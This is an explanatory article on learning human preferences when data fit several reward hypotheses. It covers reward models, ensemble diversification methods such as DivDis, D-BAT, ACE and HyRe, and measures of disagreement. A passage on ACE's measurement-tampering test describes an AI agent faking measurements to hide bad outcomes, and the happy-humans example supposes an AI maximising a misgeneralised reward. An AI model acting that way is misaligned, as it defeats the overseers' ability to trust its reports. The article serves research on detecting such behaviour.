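# Using several hypotheses about human preferences to decide when to ask and when to act cautiously

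## Why examples of preferences leave new cases undecided

In preference learning, a machine learning system works out what people want from examples of their judgment or behaviour, instead of following a goal written by a programmer. The examples may be choices between two options, ratings, demonstrations of a task, or labels such as "good" and "bad". They cover a limited range of situations, and several accounts of what the person wants usually fit them equally well. Those accounts can imply different actions in a new situation. One proposal in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, is for the system to keep several of these accounts, act on them when they agree, and otherwise ask a person or take an action that is acceptable under all of them.

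### Reward functions and the data behind them

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. When a system learns such a rule from human choices, ratings, demonstrations or labels, the result is a preference model (people who build chatbots usually say "reward model"). For language models the usual recipe starts from pairs. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links the picks to the hidden rewards:

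P(b preferred to a) = σ(r(b) − r(a)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If both responses have the same reward, each is equally likely to be picked. If b's reward is 2 points higher, its chance of being picked is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward function r to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this, in its chapter on preference data, as logistic regression on reward differences.

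The formula uses only differences in reward, so the picks never determine r completely. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues note in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). This doesn't matter if the system only ranks responses to the same prompt. Problems arise when reward functions agree on every ranking in the data but rank some new pair in opposite orders.

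A hypothesis is a candidate account of what people want, usually one reward function. The plausible set contains the hypotheses that fit the human data well enough to keep. Some methods also give each hypothesis a probability, and the probabilities after accounting for the data are called the posterior. Underspecification means that the data fit several hypotheses that differ on new cases. It matters in novel situations, which are cases unlike those in the training data (also called "out-of-distribution").

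In *Asking Smarter Questions*, for example, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) write a robot arm's reward as a weighted sum of features of the scene, such as the distance from a stove or from a person, so each list of weights is one hypothesis. Someone who shows the arm how to carry a knife across a kitchen may steer carefully round the hot stove and pay less attention to how close the blade comes to people. The demonstrations then determine the weight on the stove but provide little useful evidence about the weight on people. A standard posterior calculation assumes that all of the teaching was equally deliberate, so it can treat the person's lack of care in demonstrating a feature as evidence that the feature doesn't matter to them, and converge on a wrong weight.

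Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much language models trained on the same preference data differ in their judgements of new responses. They pretrained five copies of a model from scratch, changing only the random seed, and then trained each copy five times on the same task data, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 preference models for each task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. On held-out examples similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points for any task and size. The researchers then used each model to select the best of 16 new responses. On both a summarisation task and a dialogue task, two models from different pretraining runs selected different responses more than half the time at all three sizes.

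Some of those splits are probably between responses of nearly equal quality, so the count alone exaggerates how much they matter. But models that shared a pretraining run with the model choosing the responses rated its choices clearly higher than other models did. All the models were trained on the same preference data, so the random seed used in pretraining decided these cases, and annotators had no part in that stage.

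These models are small and old by current standards. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) argues that newer models have the same problem, because limited preference data cannot separate the true reward function from incorrect alternatives, but it relies on earlier work for this claim. *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026) reports new measurements of three models that score videos of robots at work. The models ordered pairs of outcomes correctly 72 to 77% of the time on simple pick-and-place tasks, but their accuracy was close to chance on more complex ones. When a robot failed, their scores kept rising. The paper attributes this to the models putting too much weight on signs of progress that were only correlated with success in training. If the training videos contain few failures, rewarding a robot for looking busy fits them about as well as rewarding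 it for doing the task well. Similarly, for text, *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected response in a dataset is obviously bad, a model may learn about format and coarse refusals but miss subtle truthfulness.

### The tank classifier and the happy humans

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) recounts the standard illustration of underspecification, a story that is probably apocryphal. Researchers wanted an algorithm that could spot tanks hidden among trees, so they photographed empty woods on one day and woods with concealed tanks on the next. The trained classifier did extremely well, even on held-out photographs, but did badly on new ones. The first day had been sunny and the second cloudy, and the classifier had learned to measure brightness.

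Gwern looked for a primary source for the tank story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found none. The versions contradict one another. In some, the task is to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. In one, the giveaway is the angle of the shadows in morning and afternoon pictures, and in another it is a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. Gwern traces the story's likely origin to a question Edward Fredkin asked a speaker at a 1960s conference. Even Dreyfus and Dreyfus call the story a "legend" in their 1992 version, which Soares cites and jefftk quotes in *Detecting Tanks*.

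*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) cites a classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. It was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so it was useless for finding untreated patients.

In the tank story, which may not be true, the hypotheses "there is a tank" and "the picture is dark" give the same label to every photograph in the collection. The held-back photographs came from the same two days, so testing on them could not reveal the difference. A picture of a tank in sunshine would reveal it, and a single human label on that picture would eliminate one of the hypotheses, provided the system had considered both. A learner that stops at the first rule that fits the photographs will often stop at brightness, because brightness is simpler.

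In the second standard example, which concerns a system that acts, developers train a powerful AI on videos of happy humans so that it will make people happy. Every video scores well under both the reward function "make humans happy" and the reward function "make videos of happy humans". An AI that adopted the second might fill the world with such videos. In Soares's version, the training data contains real cases of happy people, rated highly, and real cases of suffering, rated poorly. The simplest generalisation may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, in which case the system would build animatronic dolls. Whoever assembled the data could easily have left out a low-rated example of fake happiness because the point seemed too obvious to need one.

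A system that searches for high-scoring actions tends to find awkward cases, which a classifier meets only by chance, because a flaw in the learned reward often produces an unusually high score. Eisenstein and colleagues found a mild form of this in language models. As they trained a model to increase its reward, the 25 preference models agreed less about its responses.

### Where the proposal came from

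Soares wrote his report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of very capable AI. It appeared in January 2015 as the last of six papers on the institute's research agenda, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). He concluded from the tanks and the dolls that a training set covering every relevant dimension its makers can think of may still miss some. A safe learner would therefore have to find the dimensions along which it has no data and ask its operators about them. He warned that the system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and not ask whether brains are necessary until long after the programmers had lost interest.

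Soares and Fallenstein's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* lists the problem as "Ambiguity Identification". It suggests that systems generate queries, which are questions put to a person to rule out hypotheses. These queries would resemble earlier training examples but differ from them along the ambiguous dimension. In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues put the problem first among eight research areas in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and called it "inductive ambiguity identification". They say they took the name from Soares and Fallenstein, though they are sometimes credited with it themselves.

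Their paper connected the problem to existing work on active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a person should label. Soares had written about neglected dimensions, whereas Taylor and colleagues described a learner that starts with many hypotheses and keeps those that gave the training data a high enough likelihood. Some ambiguity remains as long as more than one hypothesis is left. This description is easier to turn into a program than Soares's, because a program can compare the outputs of two hypotheses without anyone naming the dimension on which they differ.

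Stuart Armstrong, of the Oxford company Aligned AI, approaches the problem through concept extrapolation. Franklin and colleagues, including Armstrong, define this as taking a concept, feature or goal that people defined in a narrow training context and extending it safely to a more general one. For example, doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts. A police AI using the old definition would arrest them for multiple killings. Armstrong calls this separation of features that used to occur together "model splintering", and in a post written with Gorman he uses "value splintering" for cases where it makes a reward function or goal invalid. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he described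 a continuum of difficulty. At one end is a car painted a new colour, which is plainly still a car. At the other is a change in the basic categories of the world model, where it may be quite unclear what to do.

More careful data collection would not always solve this problem, even if it might have in the tank story. In the death example, no set of cases gathered before the first heart transplant, however carefully, would have included the one where different definitions of death gave different answers.

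Together, these ideas give a three-step procedure. First, the system produces several hypotheses that fit the human data, for instance by training models to agree on the labelled examples and differ on new situations that no person has labelled. Second, it checks whether the hypotheses recommend different actions in the case at hand. Third, if they do, it asks a person or takes a conservative action, one that is acceptable under every plausible hypothesis. In the game CoinRun, the training levels always place the coin at the far right, so the hypotheses would be "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". In a level with the coin somewhere else, a cautious player could pick it up on the way to the end.

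### The robot and the drawing

An invented case shows why the third step matters. A cleaning robot has only ever seen litter on floors, and its user has always wanted the litter thrown away. Today it finds a child's drawing on the floor. Two hypotheses fit its past experience equally well. Under hypothesis A, the user wants clear floors. Under hypothesis B, the user wants valued things kept, and wanted the litter thrown away because nobody valued it. The robot assigns probability 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B, and it can take one of three actions.

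| Action | Score under A (probability 0.9) | Score under B (probability 0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the drawing | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Put it on the table | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Leave it on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of an action is its average score, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis. Discarding the drawing has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, and the table has 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. A robot that maximises expected value therefore throws the drawing away, even though this is a disaster under B and the table is a decent result under both hypotheses. A robot that considered only A would do the same, so keeping two hypotheses has not protected the drawing.

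The decision also depends on a poorly supported probability. Discarding is the better choice only while the probability of A is above 52/59, or about 0.88. The litter is equally likely under A and B, so by Bayes' rule no amount of it could change the odds between them. The nine-to-one odds were therefore set before any litter was observed, perhaps because the designers gave simpler rules a higher starting probability. The user may also want something that neither hypothesis describes, and comparing A with B would not reveal this.

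The 0.9 expresses uncertainty about what one person wants, which the robot could resolve by asking the user. Suppose instead that two people share the house, and one wants clear floors while the other wants the drawings kept. Even if the robot knew both wishes perfectly, it would still face a conflict. Asking each person more about what they want would not resolve it, because the robot lacks a rule for whose wishes count and how to combine them. Soares and Fallenstein separate the two issues in a footnote to their agenda. They allow that the preferences to learn might belong to the operators, to all humans or to all sapient creatures, and add that any of these choices would still require a solution to the learning problem.

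In practice the two can look alike. Preference datasets often pool the choices of many annotators. If half of them firmly prefer short answers and half firmly prefer long ones, fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the even split gives both kinds of answer the same reward, as it would for a single annotator with no preference.

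## How a system can produce several hypotheses that fit the same data

A learning program normally returns a single reward function, so designers who want several plausible ones need a method that produces them. They can compute a posterior over many candidate reward functions, train the same model several times from different random starts, or train several models together and reward them for disagreeing about unlabelled data. In the tank story, a useful method would return both "there is a tank" and "the picture is dark", but most methods return several copies of just one of these.

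### A posterior over reward functions

When the candidates are few enough to list, Bayes' rule gives each one a probability:

P(r | D) ∝ P(D | r) × P(r)

Here D is the human data, r is one candidate reward function, P(r) is its probability before any data, and P(D | r) is the probability of the data if r were correct. The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If the data are choices between pairs, the Bradley–Terry formula gives P(D | r).

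Suppose the robot arm in the kitchen has the reward w₁ × (distance from the stove) + w₂ × (distance from people). Each weight can be 0, 1 or 2, which makes nine hypotheses, all equally likely at first. A person compares five pairs of paths. The two paths in each pair pass equally close to people, but one runs a unit farther from the stove, and the person always picks that one. The probability of these five picks is σ(w₁)⁵. After rescaling, the values 0, 1 and 2 for w₁ have probabilities of about 4%, 27% and 69%. The weight w₂ drops out of the calculation, so its three values keep a probability of one third each, which is correct because the choices contain no information about w₂.

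Inverse reward design computes a posterior over reward functions by treating the one a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted. Nobody can list all the reward functions that a network with billions of parameters could represent, so researchers commonly train a few networks and treat them as samples from the posterior. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach as a baseline. The approach works only if the networks differ in the right ways.

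### Why random starts tend to give near-copies

The easiest way to get several networks is to change the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. This produces some variety. Eisenstein and colleagues' preference models, which differed only in their seeds, often chose different responses from the same set of sixteen. But the networks in a plausible set need to differ in the specific respect that the data leave open, and changing the seed doesn't reliably produce that difference.

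Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested this with photographs of birds. In their training set, Waterbirds-CC, every waterbird appears against water and every land bird against land, so "label the bird" and "label the background" fit equally well. This is called a complete spurious correlation, meaning that an irrelevant feature predicts the label perfectly in training but not later. They scored models by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. An ensemble of two independently trained models scored 34.8%. Using some labelled test images to pick the better of the two raised the score only to 36.0%, so neither model was a good bird classifier.

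The usual explanation is simplicity bias. Networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, tend to settle on the simplest feature that works. Once the training error is close to zero, the network has little pressure to learn another feature. Training again from a new seed changes the starting point but does not change which feature is simplest. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour in training. An ordinary network learned the colours, and it scored 12.3% on randomly coloured digits, where guessing would give 10%.

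A preference for simplicity does not fully explain why independently trained models end up so similar. In a toy problem with three equally useful inputs, Lee and colleagues found that each model used roughly the same mixture of all three rather than picking a single shortcut.

At larger scale, Rubinstein and colleagues trained five image classifiers from different random seeds on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They counted how many different labels the five gave each picture, from 1 (full agreement) to 5 (all different). The average was 1.05 on ordinary validation pictures and only 1.31 on wildlife photographs that fit none of ImageNet's categories. They trained only the last two layers of each network on top of a shared, frozen base, so these figures probably overstate how alike five fully separate networks would be.

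### Rewarding disagreement

Two groups published the same remedy in February 2022. Both add unlabelled examples from the new setting and train the models to match the labels on the old data while differing from each other on the new data. If the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, the unlabelled ones should include some cows in a desert. A model that labels the animal and a model that labels the background will disagree on those pictures, and nobody has to label them for training.

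Lee, Yao and Finn's method, DivDis, uses one network whose shared body feeds several small output layers called heads. Each head is a hypothesis. Training minimises

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

where

L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) × p(ŷⱼ) )

L_reg(fᵢ) = KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) )

- fᵢ is head i, and L_xent(fᵢ) is its cross-entropy on the labelled data, a standard penalty that grows as the head gives less probability to the correct label.
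- ŷᵢ is head i's prediction for an unlabelled example. p(ŷᵢ) is how often the head gives each answer, and p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) is how often each combination of answers from two heads occurs.
- KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they match.
- p(y) is the mix of labels that the designer expects, often copied from the labelled data.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count.

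L_MI is the mutual information between two heads, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. Suppose each head predicts "cow" half the time. L_MI is 0 if their predictions are unrelated. It is ln 2, or about 0.69, if they always agree or always disagree, because either prediction can then be worked out from the other. Lee and colleagues wanted L_MI to be high for opposite predictions too, because a head that reverses every prediction of another head still uses exactly the same feature. L_reg stops a head from satisfying the rest of the formula by predicting the same label for every unlabelled picture.

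On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis reached 82.4%, against 34.8% for the plain ensemble. To get the DivDis figure, the researchers labelled the 16 pictures on which the heads disagreed most and kept the more accurate head. A cautious system would stop before this step and keep both heads.

Pagliardini and colleagues' method, D-BAT, trains complete models one after another. The first, h₁, learns in the ordinary way. The second, h₂, minimises

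(1/N) × [ Σ L(h₂(x), y) + α Σ A(h₁, h₂; x̃) ]

A(h₁, h₂; x̃) = −log( p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0) )

The first sum runs over the labelled examples x with labels y, and the second over the unlabelled examples x̃. N scales the total, L is the ordinary classification loss, and α sets the weight on disagreement. For x̃, p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives to class 0, and so on. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the two models would give different answers if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. The researchers first tried to train both models at once and found this unstable.

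The method comes from a worst-case argument. The correct labels for the new data are unknown, but if some function labels both the training data and the new data correctly, it is one of the functions that fit the training data. So h₁'s error on the new data can be no larger than its greatest disagreement with any of those functions, and h₂ is an attempt to find the one that disagrees with h₁ most. The argument depends on realizability, the assumption that the plausible set contains a correct hypothesis.

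D-BAT raised accuracy on the coloured digits from 12.3% to 90.2%. A harder test joined a handwritten 0 to a picture of a car and a handwritten 1 to a picture of a truck, and the vehicle was the correct feature. Ordinary training scored 50.0%, the same as guessing, and D-BAT scored 73.3%. When the unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and other things in place of cars and trucks, D-BAT's accuracy fell to 58.0%. According to the paper, a badly chosen unlabelled set can also add a new shortcut. If the new pictures are easy to tell apart from the old ones, h₂ can learn to recognise which set a picture came from and disagree with h₁ only on the new set, without learning anything about vehicles.

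### How much disagreement is right

Both loss functions assume something about how often the hypotheses should differ. Suppose the tank classifier is given 1,000 new photographs, and classifying by darkness and classifying by tanks give different answers on 100 of them. The pair of hypotheses we want agrees on the other 900, and D-BAT penalises it for each agreement. DivDis has a milder version of this problem because it pushes for unrelated answers. When the classes are evenly balanced, that means disagreeing on half the photographs.

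Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that the accuracy of D-BAT and DivDis depends on how often the shortcut and the truth differ in the unlabelled data. In a two-dimensional toy problem, they proved that D-BAT recovers the correct rule when the two differ on every unlabelled point, and that a version of DivDis that trains one model at a time recovers it when they differ on half. On the joined digit-and-vehicle pictures, each method was most accurate at that same rate. At other rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and neither adjusting the weight on disagreement nor adding hypotheses made up the loss.

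In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues make the rate an explicit setting. They call the share of new cases on which at least two of the concepts differ the mix rate, and their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), needs only a lower bound on it. The heads are pushed apart on the cases where they already disagree most and left alone elsewhere. With two heads, the loss on unlabelled data is

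L_T = (1/k₀₁) Σ_{x in Top(0,1)} [ ℓ(0 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(1 | x, θ₂) ] + (1/k₁₀) Σ_{x in Top(1,0)} [ ℓ(1 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(0 | x, θ₂) ]

- θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two heads.
- ℓ(c | x, θ) is −log of the probability that a head gives to class c for example x.
- Top(0,1) is the set of k₀₁ unlabelled examples for which "head 1 answers 0 and head 2 answers 1" is most probable. That probability is head 1's probability of 0 times head 2's probability of 1. Top(1,0) is the same with the answers swapped.
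- k₀₁ is the number of unlabelled examples times the assumed minimum share of (0,1) cases, rounded down, and k₁₀ is the equivalent for (1,0).

The full objective adds the ordinary loss of both heads on the labelled data, and a weight on each half of L_T.

As an example, one training step on the tank problem could use the batch sizes from the paper's image experiments and a lower bound of 0.1 split equally between the two kinds of disagreement.

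1. The program draws 32 labelled photographs and 64 unlabelled ones, and each head gives its probability of "tank" for all of them.
2. It computes both heads' loss on the 32 labelled photographs.
3. For each unlabelled photograph, it computes the probability of (0,1) and of (1,0). A dark picture of an empty wood might get 0.70 from head 1 and 0.40 from head 2. Its probability of (1,0) is 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42.
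4. It picks the top three photographs for each kind of disagreement, because 64 × 0.05 is 3.2. Suppose the dark wood is one of them.
5. It treats the six photographs as if they had labels. For the dark wood, head 1's target is "tank" and head 2's is "no tank", so the photograph's loss is −ln 0.70 − ln 0.60, or about 0.87. The other 58 unlabelled photographs add nothing.
6. It adds up the losses and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total. Head 1 becomes surer that the dark wood contains a tank, and head 2 surer that it doesn't. The next batch gets a fresh selection.

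The two heads start out differing only in their random parameters, so those small differences determine which photographs rank highest. ACE then enlarges the differences. In the experiments, the researchers also raised the bound gradually from zero, so early mistakes counted for less.

A cloudy photograph with an obvious tank gets 0.95 from head 1 and 0.90 from head 2. ACE ignores it. D-BAT gives it a penalty of −ln(0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10), about 1.97, compared with only 0.62 for the dark wood, so the penalty is largest on the picture that both heads get right.

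Daniels and colleagues prove that, for two concepts that match perfectly in training, the correct pair gets the lowest possible ACE loss whenever the assumed minimum for each kind of disagreement is no higher than its true rate. The same is true of D-BAT only at a mix rate of 1, and of DivDis only at the one rate that makes the two concepts independent. The proof establishes that the loss doesn't penalise the correct pair, but not that training will find it. They note that ordinary training, with no disagreement term, trivially passes the same test.

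The proof also doesn't account for batch size, and small batches can violate its condition. If the true rate of each kind of disagreement is exactly 5%, then by the binomial formula about 37% of batches of 64 will contain fewer than three cases of a given kind. In those batches, ACE pushes the heads to disagree on at least one picture where they should agree.

### How ACE performed

The main experiment used six datasets with complete spurious correlations. The three simple ones were a grid of points and two sets of joined pictures. The other three were a set of faces in which hair colour matched gender, a set of sentence pairs in which contradictions always contained negation words, and Waterbirds-CC. The researchers compared ACE, DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training, varying the mix rate from 0.1 to 1.0 and running every setting with three seeds. They scored one head against the intended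 concept and the other against the rival, using the test labels to decide which head to match with which concept. Scoring both heads suits the alignment proposal better than measuring only the best head's accuracy, because a system that compares hypotheses needs the rival as well.

ACE did best of all the methods at a true mix rate of 0.1 when its bound was 0.1, and at rates of 0.5 and above when its bound was 0.5. It did badly with the 0.5 bound when the true rate was lower. When the bound was 0.1, its accuracy dropped as the true rate rose, even though the condition in the proof still held. So the bound has to be fairly close to the true rate, not just below it. DivDis peaked at a rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0, as expected from Benoit and colleagues' analysis.

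A second experiment used the original Waterbirds data, whose training set contains some exceptions to the correlation. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

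For the bird, ACE's lead over DivDis is within the variation between runs. The two methods differ clearly in the background column, where ACE's second head learned the rival concept and DivDis's learned only a rough version of it. D-BAT's poor result seems to come from its first model. When the researchers gave the methods separate background labels, so that the first model learned the background cleanly, D-BAT's average on birds rose to 89.6%.

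Choosing the bound without labels is the weak point. The researchers suggest trying many values and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably raise the loss on held-out data. This gave a strong signal on the artificial datasets and a moderate one on the realistic ones. But they picked the cut-off while knowing the true mix rates and test scores, and they call the choice ad hoc. Two of the researchers, Armstrong and Gorman, work at Aligned AI, which part-funded the research, and the paper lists a patent on ACE as pending.

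The paper's test closest to alignment is on measurement tampering. An AI agent does a task, and several measurements indicate whether the outcome was good. On trusted cases the measurements are always accurate, so "the outcome was good" and "every measurement was positive" fit the data equally well. On untrusted cases the agent may have tampered with the measurements to hide a bad outcome, and the detector has to tell real successes from faked ones. The test used two datasets, *Diamond in a Vault* and *Generated Stories*, with language models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters. The agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the researchers trained for only one kind of disagreement, where the measurements look good but the outcome is bad.

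They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random real success above a random fake, where 0.5 is guessing. ACE did better than DivDis on both datasets, and both beat simple baselines. The best method was an existing one that looks for evidence of tampering by training on cases where the measurements contradict one another. It scored 0.985 and 0.961. ACE came within 0.01 of it on *Diamond in a Vault* but fell short on *Generated Stories*. ACE's task was harder because it had no access to the measurements on the untrusted cases. This means it would still be usable against an agent that tampers too well to leave contradictions. However, the setting was nearly ideal for ACE, because its bound was 0.1 and about 10% of the untrusted cases were fakes, a share that someone facing an unknown agent would not know.

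### What disagreement cannot supply

A good estimate of the mix rate would not be enough, because hypotheses can differ in useless ways. Suppose four new pictures should all be labeled 1. A flexible network can fit the training data and still label these four in any way. Seven such hypotheses might label them 0000, 1100, 0011, 1010, 0101, 1001 and 0110. Any two of these differ on at least half the pictures, so the set looks diverse, but none of the seven gets more than half the pictures right. Benoit and colleagues prove more generally that for n new examples with two possible labels, there can be 2n − 1 hypotheses that differ this much and do no better than chance.

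In practice, the network's built-in biases determine how the hypotheses differ. These biases come from its architecture and its pretraining on other data. Benoit and colleagues ran DivDis and D-BAT with a range of architectures and pretraining methods, and assumed that someone would always pick the best hypothesis afterwards. Moving from the best model to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. No model came first on both of their datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which would do well.

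They also built two sets of unlabelled pictures so that switching between them reversed the ranking of two architectures, with the training data unchanged. With one set, D-BAT scored 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using ResNet18, a standard image network. With the other, it scored 55.4% using the fully connected network and 77.0% using ResNet18. A designer therefore has to choose the unlabelled data and the model together.

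More hypotheses did not help either. With the second-best model on Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's best hypothesis scored 57.1% with either two or five hypotheses, and DivDis stayed between about 48% and 52%. DivDis got worse with 64 heads. In Lee, Yao and Finn's toy problem, 20 heads had covered the whole range of straight lines that fit the data, but lines in a plane vary in only a couple of ways, far fewer than image classifiers do.

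Suitable unlabelled data is hard to collect, and Rubinstein and colleagues try to do without it. Their method, SED, encourages models to disagree on difficult training examples. It gives example n the weight αₙ = ℓₙ / (mean ℓ)², where ℓₙ is the ensemble's loss on that example and the mean is taken over the current batch. Harder examples get more weight, and all weights are low early in training, when the ensemble's errors are not yet informative. To save computation, each step compares one random pair of models.

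This produced far more variety than seeds did. One version of a five-model ensemble gave each ordinary validation picture an average of 1.36 different labels and each wildlife photograph from an unfamiliar category an average of 4.68, which is roughly the pattern a cautious system needs. Another version, tuned to detect corrupted pictures, gave five different labels to essentially every picture, including the ordinary ones, so a system that asked a person whenever its hypotheses disagreed would ask about nearly all of them.

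SED is also unsuited to complete correlations, the case that matters most here. "Tank" and "dark" give the same label to every training photograph, so disagreement on labelled data can't separate them. Two models can disagree about a training photograph only if one of them gets it wrong.

### Many heads on one preference model

The methods so far mostly concern classifiers, but a preference model that compares two responses is also a classifier. A designer could compute the D-BAT or ACE loss directly from each hypothesis's Bradley–Terry probabilities on pairs of responses that nobody has judged, but would still need a good guess at how often the hypotheses should disagree.

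*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) takes a simpler approach, without a disagreement term. Its method, HyRe, attaches 100 heads to one preference model. The heads add about 550,000 parameters to a model of 2 billion, or 0.03%. To keep the heads different, each has a "prior network", a random function that never changes and whose output is added to the head's own. The heads learn to fit the preference data despite these additions, but the random differences can survive where the data are uninformative.

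HyRe then uses a few labelled comparisons from a particular user or task to decide which heads to trust. The weight of head k is

wₖ = exp(−Lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ)

where Lₖ is the number of those comparisons that the head gets wrong. Suppose there are three heads, and on five comparisons they make 0, 1 and 3 mistakes. Their weights become about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. This is a form of Bayes' rule with the error count in place of a likelihood, so HyRe ends up with a posterior, but over 100 trained heads instead of every possible reward function. Counting errors worked better than using cross-entropy, under which a single odd example can almost eliminate a good head.

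On RewardBench, a collection of tests in which a preference model has to pick the better of two responses, the original 2-billion-parameter model scored 88.4% and the plain average of the 100 heads scored 87.1%. HyRe scored 86.5% with one labelled example per test set, 88.5% with five, and 89.7% with ten. At 2 billion parameters, the paper's claim to beat the best models of the same size with one to five examples therefore holds only for five, and by 0.1 points. An 8-billion-parameter version improved from 94.0% to 94.7% with five examples. HyRe had labels from each test set, which the models it beat did not. The best possible weighting of the heads, calculated from the test answers, would have scored 93.1% at the smaller size. That figure is optimistic, but it suggests that the heads contained useful distinctions that ten examples were too few to identify.

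Another experiment used one set of comparisons about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. The original model scored 68.0% on helpfulness and 52.2% on harmlessness. Reweighting the heads for harmlessness changed these scores to 64.2% and 57.7%, respectively. Fine-tuning the whole model for harmlessness raised the harmlessness score to 73.3% but lowered the helpfulness score to 32.1%. Reweighting therefore improved harmlessness much less than fine-tuning did, but it also reduced helpfulness far less.

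On four datasets from WILDS, a collection of tests in which real-world data change between training and use, reweighting did no better than the plain average of the heads. The researchers suspect that the heads had not learned the behaviour those tasks needed. They also have no general guarantee that the heads stay different. If all 100 heads converged on the same function, no choice of weights would change the result.

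## How disagreement is measured and what it misses

A cautious system acts when its hypotheses agree, so it needs a measure of how far they disagree and a cut-off above which it stops and asks. Several measures work well in theory, but comparing preference models with one another cannot reveal a mistake they all make, and models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

### Variance, votes and unanimity

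Suppose five preference models score two candidate responses, a and b.

| Model | Reward for a | Reward for b | Difference (b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −4.0 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

The usual measure for preference models is the variance of the reward across the ensemble:

V(x) = (1 / (M − 1)) × Σₘ (rₘ(x) − r̄(x))²

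Here M is the number of models, rₘ(x) is model m's reward for response x, and r̄(x) is the average reward.

Vote entropy ignores the size of the rewards and counts how many models choose each option:

H = −Σ_c (v_c / M) × ln(v_c / M)

where v_c is the number of votes for option c. With five models, a 5–0 vote gives 0, a 4–1 vote gives 0.50 and a 3–2 vote gives 0.67. The table has four votes for b and one for a, so H is 0.50. A model that barely prefers b counts as much as one that strongly prefers it. The simplest test is unanimity, under which the system asks whenever even one model dissents. Model 5 prefers a, so here it would ask.

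Rubinstein and colleagues use a graded version of the vote count for classifiers with many possible labels. For each label, they take the highest probability that any model gives it, then add these up. With five models, the sum is 1 if they all give the same label a probability of 1, and 5 if each gives a different label a probability of 1. Their formula then divides the sum by the number of labels.

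### Putting rewards on one scale

The five rewards for b have a variance of about 41, mostly because model 2 gives everything a high score and model 3 gives everything a low one. Training on pairs leaves each model's zero point arbitrary, so the differences in the last column measure disagreement better, and their variance is only 1.3. Taking the lowest of the five rewards would be even worse than using their variance, because model 3 gives both responses their lowest reward and the other four models would have no influence.

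Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this during training by adding a small penalty on (r(y⁺) + r(y⁻))², where y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses in a pair. The penalty pulls every model towards the same zero point. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, avoided the problem by measuring how much the probability that one response beats the other varies across models. That probability depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards.

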